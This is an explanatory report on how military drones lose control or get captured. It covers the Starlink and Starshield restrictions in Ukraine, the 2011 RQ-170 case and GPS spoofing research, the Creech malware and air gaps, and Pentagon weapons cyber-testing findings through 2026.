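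The Ukrainian volunteer group InformNapalm claims to have taken advantage of the rush to restore access by posing as a reactivation service. It says it collected details of 2,425 terminals from Russian users, some of whom paid, and that Ukrainian forces then shelled some of the locations. The BBC could not verify these claims.

### What stopped working

Russian units had used Starlink not only to fly drones but also to send reconnaissance pictures to command posts, and officers used the pictures to correct artillery fire and direct small assault groups. After the cut-off, Russian war bloggers complained that most command posts had no video. A Ukrainian source in the east told The Insider that Russian reconnaissance flights had dropped significantly, and a communications specialist said Russian soldiers had gone back to radios and wired field telephones. One Ukrainian soldier told the BBC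 that the radio traffic made Russian actions easier to understand.

Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, denied that the loss had affected drone operations. The bloggers' complaints deserve more weight than his denial, because the bloggers support the war and had no obvious reason to invent a failure on their own side.

Claims about the wider effect are less certain. The Ukrainian general staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 a day in the following week, but 1 February is a poor baseline because the average for January and February was about 180. Ukrainian troops also retook ground in the south, more than 200 square kilometres by one calculation and 49 by a more cautious one. NATO officials credited the shutdown, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, which may have contributed as much to the advance.

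### Four days to a substitute, months to a better one

Russia began to adapt within days. According to OSW, the Ukrainian adviser Serhiy Beskrestnov reported on 9 February that Russian forces were sending large numbers of their own satellite terminals to the front and using mesh networks more for their drones. In a mesh, each drone carries a radio modem that can pass messages such as orders on to the next drone.

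In 2024, Ukrainian military intelligence reported Chinese mesh modems in Russian Gerbera drones. The Gerbera began as a cheap decoy for the larger Geran attack drone, and later versions carried cameras and warheads. According to Інше ТВ's *Китай постачає РФ mesh-модеми для "Гераней" та "Гербер" і знає, для чого* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by The Insider, drones nearer the border usually pick up signals from relay stations in Russia or Belarus and pass them to drones deeper inside Ukraine.

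The investigators examined one modem from an upgraded Gerbera that appeared in summer 2026 and identified its maker as Shenzhen Xingkai Technology. Focus' *Нова партія обладнання для ударних дронів* gives the modem's line-of-sight range as 100 to 300 kilometres. The upper figure is plausible for links between aircraft but not for links to ground stations. Two drones at 1,500 metres would have a line of sight of nearly 280 kilometres, twice Bellovin's figure for a drone and a receiver on the ground.

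Posing as a Russian military supplier, the investigators obtained an invoice for 500 modems at about $2.87 million, or roughly $5,700 each, compared with about $400 for a commercial Starlink terminal. Unlike Starlink, the mesh relies on relay drones, and shooting one down can cut off the drones behind it unless they find another path. The other side can also study any modem it captures and may recover a key that other drones still use.

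### The same switch, turned on Ukraine

On 14 October 2026, during a dispute between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour, and a day later it rose again. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) cites a Ukrainian monitoring project that recorded 71 per cent fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the average for the previous month, though one day's count is weak evidence about a campaign. A commander also reported losing drones worth more than $1 million on the first night.

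The service recovered on 24 October, and *Ukraine’s Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed* (2026) reported stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour. The speed limit returned about two weeks later. By 27 November it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to a senior Ukrainian officer cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. Another military source in the article described very heavy drone losses on some missions and said others had been cancelled.

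Nobody has accepted responsibility for the October limits. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the order to Musk. Sources who spoke to Reuters blamed the White House, and Musk said that the US government controls Starshield. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Zelensky said in November that SpaceX had denied any restriction and blamed a technical problem. Zelensky did not believe this, and a limit that stops at the edge of occupied territory does look deliberate.

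The drones had valid terminals and their pilots had permission to fly, but their connection depended on Starshield, which Ukraine did not run. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone broke Starshield's encryption or forged an order. Ukrainian units have since tried mobile phone networks, mesh radios and the Israeli satellite service HiSKY. Phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam, mesh video often lags, and HiSKY needs specialists on hand during a mission. Many Ukrainian drones are also built around SpaceX's service and often have to go back to the factory to have the link changed.

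## The RQ-170 capture of 2011 and false navigation signals

Authentication can stop a drone from accepting forged commands, but the drone also uses satellite signals to work out its position, and civil GPS signals carry no proof of origin. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone, and an Iranian engineer said that specialists had landed it with false GPS signals. This remains the most famous claim that a country has stolen a military drone in flight.

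### What both sides agreed on

The RQ-170 Sentinel is an unarmed reconnaissance drone made by Lockheed Martin. Its bat-wing shape and special coatings make it hard to detect by radar, and the United States used one to watch Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan in 2011. On 4 December that year, Iranian media reported that Iran's armed forces had brought down an American drone. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said it might be an aircraft that had gone missing over western Afghanistan late the previous week. Its operators had "lost control" of it, according to a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011).

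Iranian television showed the drone, nearly intact, on 8 December. Good Morning America reported that some American officials thought Iran might have rebuilt it for the cameras, though they called the evidence inconclusive. A former official confirmed to the Associated Press that it was a real RQ-170, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AP source* (2011). On 12 December Barack Obama said that the United States had asked for it back, which was his administration's first public confirmation that Iran had the drone, according to The Express Tribune's *Obama demands Iran return downed US drone* (2011).

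The Americans had lost control of a real RQ-170, and Iran had recovered most or all of it. Iran said it had found the aircraft at Kashmar, about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border. The two governments disagreed about why it came down, and *U.S.: Drone on display in Iran crashed* (2011) notes that Iranian officials claimed at various times to have shot it down and to have taken it over remotely.

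### Two accounts of the landing

The most detailed Iranian account comes from a single unnamed engineer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot. They then fed it false GPS signals, with a matching altitude, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. By his account, they did this without breaking into the command link, using a technique Iran had worked out from American drones it had captured or shot down earlier.

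In September 2011, before the capture, Moharam Gholizadeh, an electronic warfare commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guard, told an Iranian news agency that his forces could send a GPS-guided missile to a destination of their choosing. The engineer, however, belonged to one of the teams that studied the drone after its capture, and nothing in the article indicates that he took part in the operation itself.

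The article also describes the attack as both spoofing and "reconfiguring" the drone's GPS coordinates, which are different things. An attacker would have to get into the drone's computer to change the coordinates of the home base. Spoofing leaves those coordinates alone and changes the drone's calculation of where it is. The engineer's words fit spoofing better, since he said Iran had not cracked the control signals.

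American officials blamed a malfunction. Dawn (2011) reported their reasons before Iran had shown any pictures. The command link was heavily encrypted and went directly to a satellite, and a drone that lost the link would fly back to base by itself. Since this one had not come back, they reasoned that something must have gone badly wrong on board. Loren Thompson, the analyst who described the automatic return, was a consultant to Lockheed. His reasoning has a gap, because a drone with a false position would also fail to reach its base.

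After the engineer's interview, a senior official called his claim "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (2011). Other officials blamed a technical fault combined with an operator's mistake, according to a Reuters report cited in Lexington Institute's *Dude, Where's My Drone?*. In their account, the drone drifted down until it was too low for the impact to destroy it, and broke into a few pieces (three, according to Ynetnews) that Iran could put back together. The officials also thought that Iran had repainted the aircraft, because the one on television looked white and theirs was charcoal grey.

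Neither side has supported its account with flight data. The US Air Force published reports on the Reaper accidents in Japan and Kuwait, but no similar report on the RQ-170 appears to be public.

The Monitor's headline attributed the hijacking claim to the engineer, but other outlets soon dropped the attribution. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) presents the hijacking as fact in its headline, although its writer, David Cenciotti, doubted in the text that false signals alone could land a drone safely. *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (2011), published two days later, also reports experts' doubts, although its headline calls the engineer's claims "facts".

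### How a false position moves an aircraft

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a receiver can convert a signal's delay into a distance. It needs four satellites to work out its position and correct its own clock. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground.

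The format of the civil signals is public. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2012 that the signals were like Monopoly money, detailed in design but with no protection against forgery. A spoofer transmits imitations that are somewhat stronger than the real signals, and the receiver calculates its position from the imitations instead.

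Suppose a drone is set to hover over a fixed point, and false signals make its reported position drift east at 2 metres a second. The autopilot calculates that the drone is drifting east, so it flies west at the same speed to compensate. The crew's map shows the drone staying over the point, but it is actually 120 metres west of it after a minute and 1.2 kilometres west after ten.

If false signals place the drone 10 kilometres east of its true position, it flies every leg of its route 10 kilometres too far west. To make it land at the wrong airfield, the attacker has to build up an error as large as the distance between that airfield and the intended one.

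The attacker can only divert the drone from its intended route, so he has to know or guess that route. If the crew changes it halfway through, the same false signals will send the drone somewhere else.

### The White Sands test

Humphreys and his students tried this on a real aircraft on 19 June 2012, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Department of Homeland Security had agreed to the experiment on condition that the university supplied everything, including the target. The team chose a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone about 1.5 metres long that police forces used, and did not modify it.

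The drone hovered over a sandy basin while the team sent false signals from a hilltop. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) puts the distance at 620 metres and the hover height at about 60 feet (18 metres). Humphreys told Congress that the distance was half a mile and the height 50 feet, and a press account on the website of his research group, the UT Radionavigation Laboratory, gives the distance as one kilometre.

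When the false signals indicated that the drone was rising, its autopilot made it dive. A safety pilot took over about 3 metres above the ground. The team concluded from this and other trials that it had achieved short-term control in all three dimensions.

Two features of the Hornet Mini failed to protect it from the false signals. Its receiver discarded any satellite signal that disagreed with the rest, but the false signals all agreed. The drone also measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height reported by GPS, but its software used the GPS vertical speed to predict the height before correcting the prediction with the altimeter. The false climb therefore still affected the height estimate, and the altimeter was not enough to keep the aircraft up.

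Conditions favoured the attackers, who owned the drone, knew where it was and had a clear view of it at short range. The drone also relied on civil GPS. Even so, they found precise control difficult. Once the false signals had misled the autopilot about the drone's position, the attackers had to steer it themselves, which required knowing its real location to within metres at every moment. Shepard and colleagues concluded that a spoofer can be used to crash a drone without much difficulty, but that it is hard to control the drone precisely this way.

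The spoofer's parts cost between $1,000 and $2,000, though the software took four years to develop. Humphreys estimated that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build a similar device with a year of dedicated work. He thought advanced states could easily do so, but that criminals and terrorists without special training probably could not.

The group later published the theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), which defines a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of position and speed. This definition covers only the drone's calculations, so a captured drone can still crash into a hill. The paper also distinguishes open attacks from covert ones, in which the attacker has to avoid alarms both in the receiver and in the software that compares GPS with the other sensors.

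Kerns and colleagues describe the control in their field test as "rudimentary" and report that the drone crashed after navigation errors from which it could not recover. Humphreys instead describes a safety pilot preventing a crash, though the two accounts may refer to different flights. Either way, the experiments reached the third level of compromise, in which an attacker misleads the drone. Humphreys called this hijacking, although the drone never accepted an order from his team.

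The University of Texas at Austin presented the White Sands test as the first clear demonstration that anyone could commandeer a drone by GPS spoofing. The loss of the RQ-170 had raised that fear but had not confirmed it, according to the university's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*.

### Could it have worked on the RQ-170?

The engineer's account depends first on what the drone did when it lost its link. Its programming is secret, and published descriptions conflict. Thompson said it would fly home. Peter Singer, an expert on military robots, told the Associated Press it would circle or land. Cenciotti wrote in The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) that it would circle until the link came back or the fuel ran out.

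The false landing could only have worked if the drone was programmed both to return to base and to land there without a crew. Cenciotti doubted that it was programmed to land itself, because a crew near the runway normally landed such drones by direct radio, as with the Reaper. If the RQ-170 only circled, false signals could still have moved the circle deeper into Iran, and the drone would have come down there when its fuel ran out. He thought something like this might have happened, but admitted he was speculating.

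Encryption is a bigger obstacle. A military drone should navigate by encrypted military GPS signals, which Shepard and colleagues considered incredibly difficult to forge, and they called the Iranian claims "highly questionable". Some experts suggested that Iran might have got around the encryption by jamming the military signals and forging civil ones, if the drone was programmed to switch to civil GPS when it lost the military signals. Nobody has shown that it was programmed this way. But Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Monitor that even modern combat-grade GPS was very open to manipulation. According to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), a WIRED article that included an interview with Humphreys called the attack plausible but much harder than Iran had implied.

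The drone probably also had an inertial navigation system, which measures the aircraft's acceleration and rotation and calculates its position from them, so it needs no outside signal. Cenciotti pointed out that even some GPS-guided bombs carry inertial systems, and found it hard to believe that such an important drone would rely on GPS alone.

Humphreys gave Congress rough estimates of how much false acceleration a spoofer could add without an inertial system detecting it. The limit might be 0.5 metres per second squared on a small drone with poor sensors, and 0.1 on a larger aircraft with better ones. If the second figure applied to the RQ-170, the attacker would have had to control its receiver for at least 50 minutes to build up an error of 225 kilometres, the minimum distance between Kashmar and any base in Afghanistan. The drift would have had to accelerate for 25 minutes, to 150 metres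 a second, then slow down for another 25. These limits apply only if the drone's software checks for suspicious accelerations, and nobody outside the programme knows whether the RQ-170's did.

Iran would also have had to find a stealth aircraft. The Lexington Institute argued that without a precise location, Iran would have needed very powerful jammers, which would have disrupted mobile phones and other electronics over a huge area. Iran had reportedly bought Avtobaza, a Russian system that detects radar and radio emissions, and the defence journalist Stephen Trimble thought it could have helped target the drone's communications link. Cenciotti suggested that the drone might have flown predictable routes near nuclear sites. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who doubted the engineer's account, still wrote in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011) that he found the question of how Iran had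 located the drone intensely interesting.

The engineer said that the landing site and the home base were at nearly the same altitude, but that a difference of a few metres damaged the underside. This is plausible as far as altitude goes, because an autopilot that brings an aircraft down to a stored runway height would hit the ground too early if the ground were higher. But as Cenciotti noted, an automatic landing also depends on the runway's direction and a clear approach, so Iran would have needed a site that matched in those respects too.

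The pictures showed a dent in the left wing, and banners hid the underside. Analysts cited by Iran Times thought a wing might have broken off and that Iran had quickly repaired it. The drone might have run out of fuel and glided down, tearing off its undercarriage. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman said it could also have stayed largely intact in a flat spin, in which an aircraft falls belly first. Damage underneath therefore fits the engineer's account and the American one equally well. A view of the wheels might have helped, because lowered landing gear would suggest the drone had begun a landing sequence.

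The public evidence does not establish an electronic attack on the RQ-170 at any level of the five-level scale. The loss of control could be the result of denying or of a fault. Misleading is possible but would have required Iran to overcome several obstacles at once. The engineer said that Iran had not broken into the command link, so even his account does not describe hijacking in the strict sense.

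### What M-code prevents

Military GPS already had encrypted signals in 2011. In 2012 IEEE Spectrum published a drone industry statement that military receivers used a special module to counter spoofing and that some drones had inertial systems as a backup. GPS satellites launched since 2005 broadcast a newer military signal, M-code, but equipping aircraft and weapons with receivers for it has taken much longer.

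The pattern of an M-code signal depends on a secret key. A receiver with the key can detect the pattern, but an attacker without it cannot generate a matching signal. The attack at White Sands would therefore fail against a receiver that accepted only M-code. M-code also uses frequencies somewhat apart from the civil ones, so American forces can jam civil GPS in an area and still navigate.

M-code resists jamming better than the older signals but does not prevent it. A jammer 20 kilometres away is a thousand times closer than a satellite, so each watt it transmits towards the receiver arrives about a million times stronger. A receiver can make up some of the difference by matching what it receives against the signal's expected pattern, and a directional antenna can make up more, but both have limits.

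Encryption does not fully prevent replay. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes meaconing, in which an attacker rebroadcasts genuine signals after a delay so that the receiver calculates a wrong position. A delay of one millionth of a second makes a satellite appear 300 metres further away. The code in the signal will still look correct, though an accurate clock or a good inertial system may expose the error.

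A drone that switches to civil GPS without further checks when it loses M-code is open to the combined attack that some experts suggested was used against the RQ-170. Many small drones have no M-code receiver, because it brings the same problems with keys and export controls as certified link equipment.

### Navigation without GPS in 2026

A drone that can navigate without satellites can disregard satellite signals that may be false. Inertial navigation is the oldest way to do this, but its errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer is off by 0.01 metres per second squared, the calculated position is wrong by 18 metres after a minute and by about 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors slow this growth but cost more.

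Cameras can correct the drift. The software either follows features on the ground from one picture to the next or compares the view with stored images of the area. This works best over roads and buildings, and poorly over water, fresh snow or cloud. Some Ukrainian attack drones guide themselves automatically at the end of a flight, which is easier than navigating hundreds of kilometres because the pilot has already found the target.

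*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) recommends checking GPS against inertial sensors, cameras or laser scanners. It also finds that small drones typically lack enough sensors to do this well, so they rely on simple tests for abnormal signals, which a sophisticated spoofer can evade. The cheapest drones, which are the least likely to have M-code, therefore also have the weakest alternatives to it.

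More sensors don't help if the software combines them badly. Many navigation systems use GPS to correct their inertial sensors, so a false GPS position can corrupt the backup too. The 2025 paper on spoofing detection describes this problem on crewed aircraft, where false GPS data can make the inertial system accumulate errors and may lead to navigation failure. A drone therefore has to recognise the false signal early and stop using it.

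The detection method in that paper relies on the directions the signals come from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so their signals should strengthen or fade differently as the antenna tilts, while signals from a single spoofer come from one direction and tend to change together. The method needs no special antenna, which would make it affordable for small drones. It only raises an alarm, so the drone still needs another way to navigate.

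By 2026, GPS-free navigation was a practical backup for well-equipped drones. Its accuracy depended on the sensors, the terrain and the length of the flight. For cheap drones, it was useful mainly over short distances or in the last part of an attack.

### Iran's claims of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and tension over the Strait of Hormuz continued after a memorandum between Washington and Tehran in June. On 29 October the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed it had used electronic warfare to seize an American MQM-170 drone over the strait and land it intact. Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, dismissed the claim, according to A News. The next day the Guard's aerospace force claimed to have captured another near Qeshm Island.

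By 16 November the Guard's navy had announced the capture of a fourth intact MQM-170. According to its statement, reported by Naval Today (2026), Iranian forces had disrupted the aircraft's control systems, taken over its flight guidance and brought it down safely south of Qeshm. The Guard also said its air defence forces had captured a total of eight drones of all types intact around the strait.

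These claims go further than the engineer's in 2011. He described a drone that landed by itself because of false signals, whereas taking over flight guidance would mean commanding the drone, the fourth level. They also concern a very different aircraft, the MQM-170, which its American manufacturer, Griffon Aerospace, describes as a low-cost aerial target that can also carry experimental equipment. Iran said the Americans were using it to locate air defences, a job that suits a cheap aircraft because the enemy may well shoot it down.

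A low-cost drone is less likely than an RQ-170 to have certified encryption, military GPS or a good inertial system. That makes the Iranian claims technically easier to believe, since the White Sands test showed what false civil signals can do to a drone without those protections. But there is less evidence that anything happened than there was in 2011, when the American president confirmed that Iran had the drone. Central Command rejected the first claim in 2026, and the later ones rest on the Guard's own statements.

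An undamaged airframe would show that Iran had the drone, but not that Iran had taken control of it in flight, because a light aircraft can also survive a landing after an engine failure or a lost link. To prove that its forces had taken control, Iran would need evidence such as recorded flight data showing the drone obeying commands that the drone's crew had not sent. Without such evidence, the RQ-170 capture does not establish that the drone's systems were compromised to any degree.

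Iran's claims in 2026 also included a REMUS 600, a torpedo-shaped American underwater vehicle that navies use to survey the seabed and look for mines. The United States said it had lost the vehicle through a malfunction. GPS spoofing is a poor explanation for such a loss, because the vehicle navigates by inertial sensors and sonar while submerged and can receive GPS signals only when it surfaces for a position fix.

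Capturing an underwater vehicle doesn't require electronics either. Engineers usually make these vehicles slightly buoyant, so one that fails may float to the surface, where a passing boat's crew can lift it out. Iran has seized unmanned vessels by hand before. In August 2022 one of its ships attached a line to an American sailing drone in the Gulf and towed it away, then released it when the US Navy intervened. Iran's possession of a REMUS 600 would therefore not be evidence of an electronic attack at any level.

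## Malware at Creech Air Force Base and the limits of an air gap

In September 2011, less than three months before Iran captured the RQ-170, the US Air Force found malware on computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Pilots at Creech flew Predators and Reapers over Afghanistan and other war zones. The Air Force said the infected computers were on a network with no outside connection, a precaution known as an air gap. The malware had apparently reached them on portable hard drives.

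### Two accounts of one infection

Wired magazine broke the story on 7 October, relying on unnamed insiders. They described a keylogger, a program that records every key a person presses, in the "cockpits" from which pilots flew the drones. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the report, *Mysterious Keylogger Infects U.S. UAV Fleet*, missions continued and nobody had confirmed a loss of classified information. "We keep wiping it off, and it keeps coming back," one source said of the malware, adding that they thought it was harmless but didn't know. Goldsmith (2011), in *Computer Virus Infects U.S. Drone Fleet*, pointed out the same day that the story left open who had introduced the malware, how, and how serious it was.

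The Air Force replied on 12 October with a statement reproduced in Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011). The Air Force had declassified some details to reassure the public. It said the malware was a credential stealer, a program that collects usernames and passwords, which it considered "more of a nuisance than an operational threat".

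The Air Force insisted that this credential stealer was not a keylogger, but the two categories overlap, because recording keystrokes is a common way to steal a password. The statement also said that the malware was not designed to transmit data. That is odd for a credential stealer, because its author needs to receive the passwords, so the Air Force may have meant only mission data. Outside researchers might have settled the question if the Air Force had named the malware, but it did not. Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos guessed that it was an ordinary program for stealing banking details. He added that if the base could neither identify the malware nor keep its computers clean, it should assume something worse.

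The accounts also differ on which machines had the malware. Wired's sources said it had reached both classified and unclassified computers. The Air Force said it was on a stand-alone network of Windows computers that supported drone missions, "separate from the flight control system". But in the same statement, the Air Force described these computers as part of the ground control system, so a pilot might reasonably have thought of them as part of the cockpit. The Air Force did not say whether staff ever moved files from the support computers to the ones that flew the aircraft, which matters more than how the computers were described.

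The Air Force and Shachtman (2011) gave contradictory accounts of who found the malware. The Air Force said that its network defence unit, the 24th Air Force, had detected it on 15 September and then told Creech. A day before that statement, Shachtman had reported in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* that officials at Creech had known for two weeks and tried to fix the problem themselves, and that the 24th Air Force learned of it from his original Wired story. His account rests on an unnamed source in network operations, while the Air Force had an obvious interest in showing that its specialists were in charge. Wired had reported that the military's automatic monitoring software raised the alarm, so an alert might have reached the 24th Air Force without anyone telling its senior officers, but there is no public confirmation of that.

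The Air Force's description of the clean-up is also hard to reconcile with Wired's. The Air Force said its tools detect this type of malware as soon as it appears and stop it from going further, yet it also mentioned several infected systems that needed cleaning. Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* noted that the Air Force did not say in its statement whether anyone had removed the malware.

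Neither account describes any effect on an aircraft. Shachtman found no sign that the malware had damaged a system or sent sensitive information outside the military, though his sources warned that a full investigation was only beginning. Charles Dodd, a security specialist who advised congressional and defence officials, went further. He told Nextgov that the virus was aimed at drones, and that anyone recording a pilot's keystrokes could control the aircraft.

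Dodd's reasoning skips a step, because malware that records a pilot's keystrokes cannot necessarily enter commands itself. To steer a drone, it would have had to send its own commands through the flight control system, and someone would have had to write those commands beforehand or get them in from outside. Dodd thought it logical that intruders had taken control, but he did not claim that they had, and he offered no evidence. The infection does not clearly reach even the "seeing" level of the five-level scale, because nothing suggests that an intruder ever received what the malware collected.

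### How malware crosses without a network

Drone crews cannot work with completely isolated computers because they need current maps and analysts want the video from each mission. According to *US Air Force calls drone fleet virus a 'nuisance'* (2011), an AFP report, Wired found that staff at Creech used removable hard drives to load map updates and move mission videos between computers. The Air Force confirmed that it had approved portable drives for transferring information and that the malware was on them.

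A drive picks up malware when someone plugs it into an infected computer and the malware copies itself alongside the legitimate files. On the next computer, the malware may run automatically or only when someone opens a file. It can then copy itself to every other drive that staff plug into that computer.

This would explain why the malware at Creech kept coming back. Staff could wipe a computer and then reinfect it with the next map update if they had not also cleaned the drive. Shared drives would also explain how one piece of malware could reach both classified and unclassified computers with no cable between them. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed. According to Wired, drone units at other bases were ordered to stop using the drives, though they presumably still needed some way to load new maps.

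To make such transfers safer, staff can first scan each drive on a separate computer, though scanners often miss new malware. They can bring files in on discs that can't be written to again. These discs can't pick up malware from the isolated network and carry it elsewhere, but they can still bring malware in. Staff can also accept only files with a valid digital signature from the supplier, but this fails if an intruder tampers with an update before the supplier signs it.

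A worm called Agent.btz had already spread through the US military's classified and unclassified networks in 2008. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed in 2010 that it had started with a flash drive in a military laptop in the Middle East. SecurityWeek quotes him calling it "the most significant breach of U.S. military computers ever". Agent.btz tried to contact an outside server for instructions, which it could do only from a computer with some route to the internet. The Pentagon banned removable drives in November 2008 but relaxed the ban in 2010, and by 2011 Creech was using approved drives.

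### What an air gap stops

An intruder on a connected computer can explore the system, try a command, see what happens and try another. Malware behind an air gap has to work without its author, who must guess in advance which programs it will find, what the operators will be doing and when it should act, and who cannot correct a wrong guess. To steer a drone this way, a hijacker would have to program the whole flight in advance, without knowing where the drone would be.

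An air gap also makes it difficult to get stolen data out. Passwords collected on the support network at Creech could have got out only if someone carried them off on a drive and later plugged it into a connected computer, which might take weeks or never happen. Even if they got out, a password is of little use to a thief who can't reach the computer it unlocks, unless its owner has also used it elsewhere.

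An air gap gives much less protection against malware that carries all its instructions with it. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, attacked the equipment that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges, on a network with no internet connection. It changed the centrifuges' speed until many of them broke, while showing the operators normal readings. It needed no outside guidance because its developers, widely believed to be American and Israeli, had studied the plant's equipment in detail before releasing it.

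The Creech malware and Stuxnet both probably crossed an air gap on removable drives. Dodd compared the two and said that both were tailored to particular control systems, but there is no public evidence that the Creech malware contained anything specific to drones.

An attacker who only wanted to keep drones on the ground would need less knowledge than Stuxnet required. Malware that deleted maps or mission plans from the support computers might delay flights without reaching flight control. The Air Force said the malware at Creech was not designed to corrupt files, so by its account the base did not face even this lesser threat.

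A drone system also cannot be fully air-gapped, because the computers that fly the aircraft have to exchange data with it by radio. Isolating the support network removes one route of attack but does not protect the command link.

### Testers who took control in a day

No one has shown that the malware at Creech was aimed at drones. The Pentagon's own test teams, however, attack American weapons to find their weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed reports of such tests from 2012 to 2017 on weapons still in development. Its report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), concluded that nearly all the major weapons programmes tested had weaknesses that could endanger a mission.

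In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, although a Pentagon test official cautioned that such times matter little because a determined enemy could spend months or years trying. Several teams found passwords on the internet because the programmes had installed commercial software without changing its default passwords.

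One test team took over the operators' terminals and could see their screens live, manipulate the system and watch how the operators responded. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third copied 100 gigabytes of data. Parts of some systems shut down when testers merely scanned them, and one test had to stop for safety reasons.

The operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another escaped notice even though it was deliberately conspicuous. One system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. When a team rebooted a different system, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. These were not the systems at Creech, but the results are a reason for caution about the Air Force's assurance that its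 tools catch malware immediately.

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a security test. Several pointed out that weapons typically have no direct connection to the internet. The auditors replied that an attacker might still reach an isolated system through USB devices and compact discs, and that there are less obvious routes into weapons, such as radio and radar receivers. One weapon that was tested kept out remote attackers but not insiders or "near-siders", the Pentagon's term for people who have physical access to a system but no permission to use it, such as visitors touring a warship.

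Officials also complained that the tests were unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the NSA disagreed, arguing that the extra access made up for limits on time and money that real attackers do not have. Their argument is good if the enemy is a state with years to prepare, but weaker if it is a small group with little money. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The tests also tended to leave out specialised components that an advanced enemy might attack.

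Some programmes had received warnings and done little about them. One programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the others to take control. Officials blamed a contractor's error. Fixing a weapon is also slower than updating an office computer, because a faulty update could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile. One programme was supposed to install security updates within 21 days of their release, but fully testing an update could take months.

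GAO withheld the names of the weapons for security reasons, so the public cannot tell whether any were drones. It also did not say how many had air gaps, or whether the testers had to cross one. Some programmes may have fixed their weaknesses before the weapons entered service.

### Results and cutbacks in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests. The office's teams found the military's networks harder to break into in fiscal 2018, but the office estimated that the defences were not improving faster than the attackers (Edwards, 2019, *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture*). In January 2025, it still did not have enough facilities, tools and expertise to test major weapons against cyberattack and other new threats (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation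 warfare*).

In its latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), DOT&E judged whether 12 systems were survivable, meaning roughly that they could withstand the attacks they might face in combat. It rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. Vulnerability to cyberattack was the main reason for the poor ratings. Over the previous nine years, DOT&E had rated only 30 per cent of systems survivable.

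Half is better than 30 per cent, but if two of the 12 had failed instead of passing, the share would have been a third. The ratings also cannot show whether weapons have improved since the GAO review, because a weapon can have a serious weakness and still be rated survivable, and because the ratings cover physical attacks as well. The report's summary gives no separate figure for drones.

DOT&E said one limitation of its tests was that cyber testers were not allowed to test some networks and subsystems. It asked for more trained staff and more "red teams" of specialists who play the enemy. It also recommended testing relevant supply chains and the places where contractors write software.

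Meanwhile, the office has been losing staff and overseeing fewer weapons. Its oversight list had between 237 and 266 programmes in fiscal 2021 to 2024, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which describes a GAO review of June 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office removed 90 programmes after an order from Hegseth. It says the list had 173 programmes in May 2025, before the removals, but DOT&E gives that number for the end of September. The later date fits better, because 173 plus the 90 removed makes 263, within the earlier range.

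Some programmes came off the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation, a merger or the end of testing, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The remaining staff told GAO they now had more weapons to cover, often outside their own fields, and reported particular gaps in electronic warfare. GAO concluded that this made soldiers more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but Defense News notes that GAO did not identify any such weapon in service.

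Pressure to work quickly is unlikely to ease. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, the Pentagon still struggles to deliver new technology quickly and within budget. Longer security tests generally find more weaknesses, so programmes that shorten testing may miss some.

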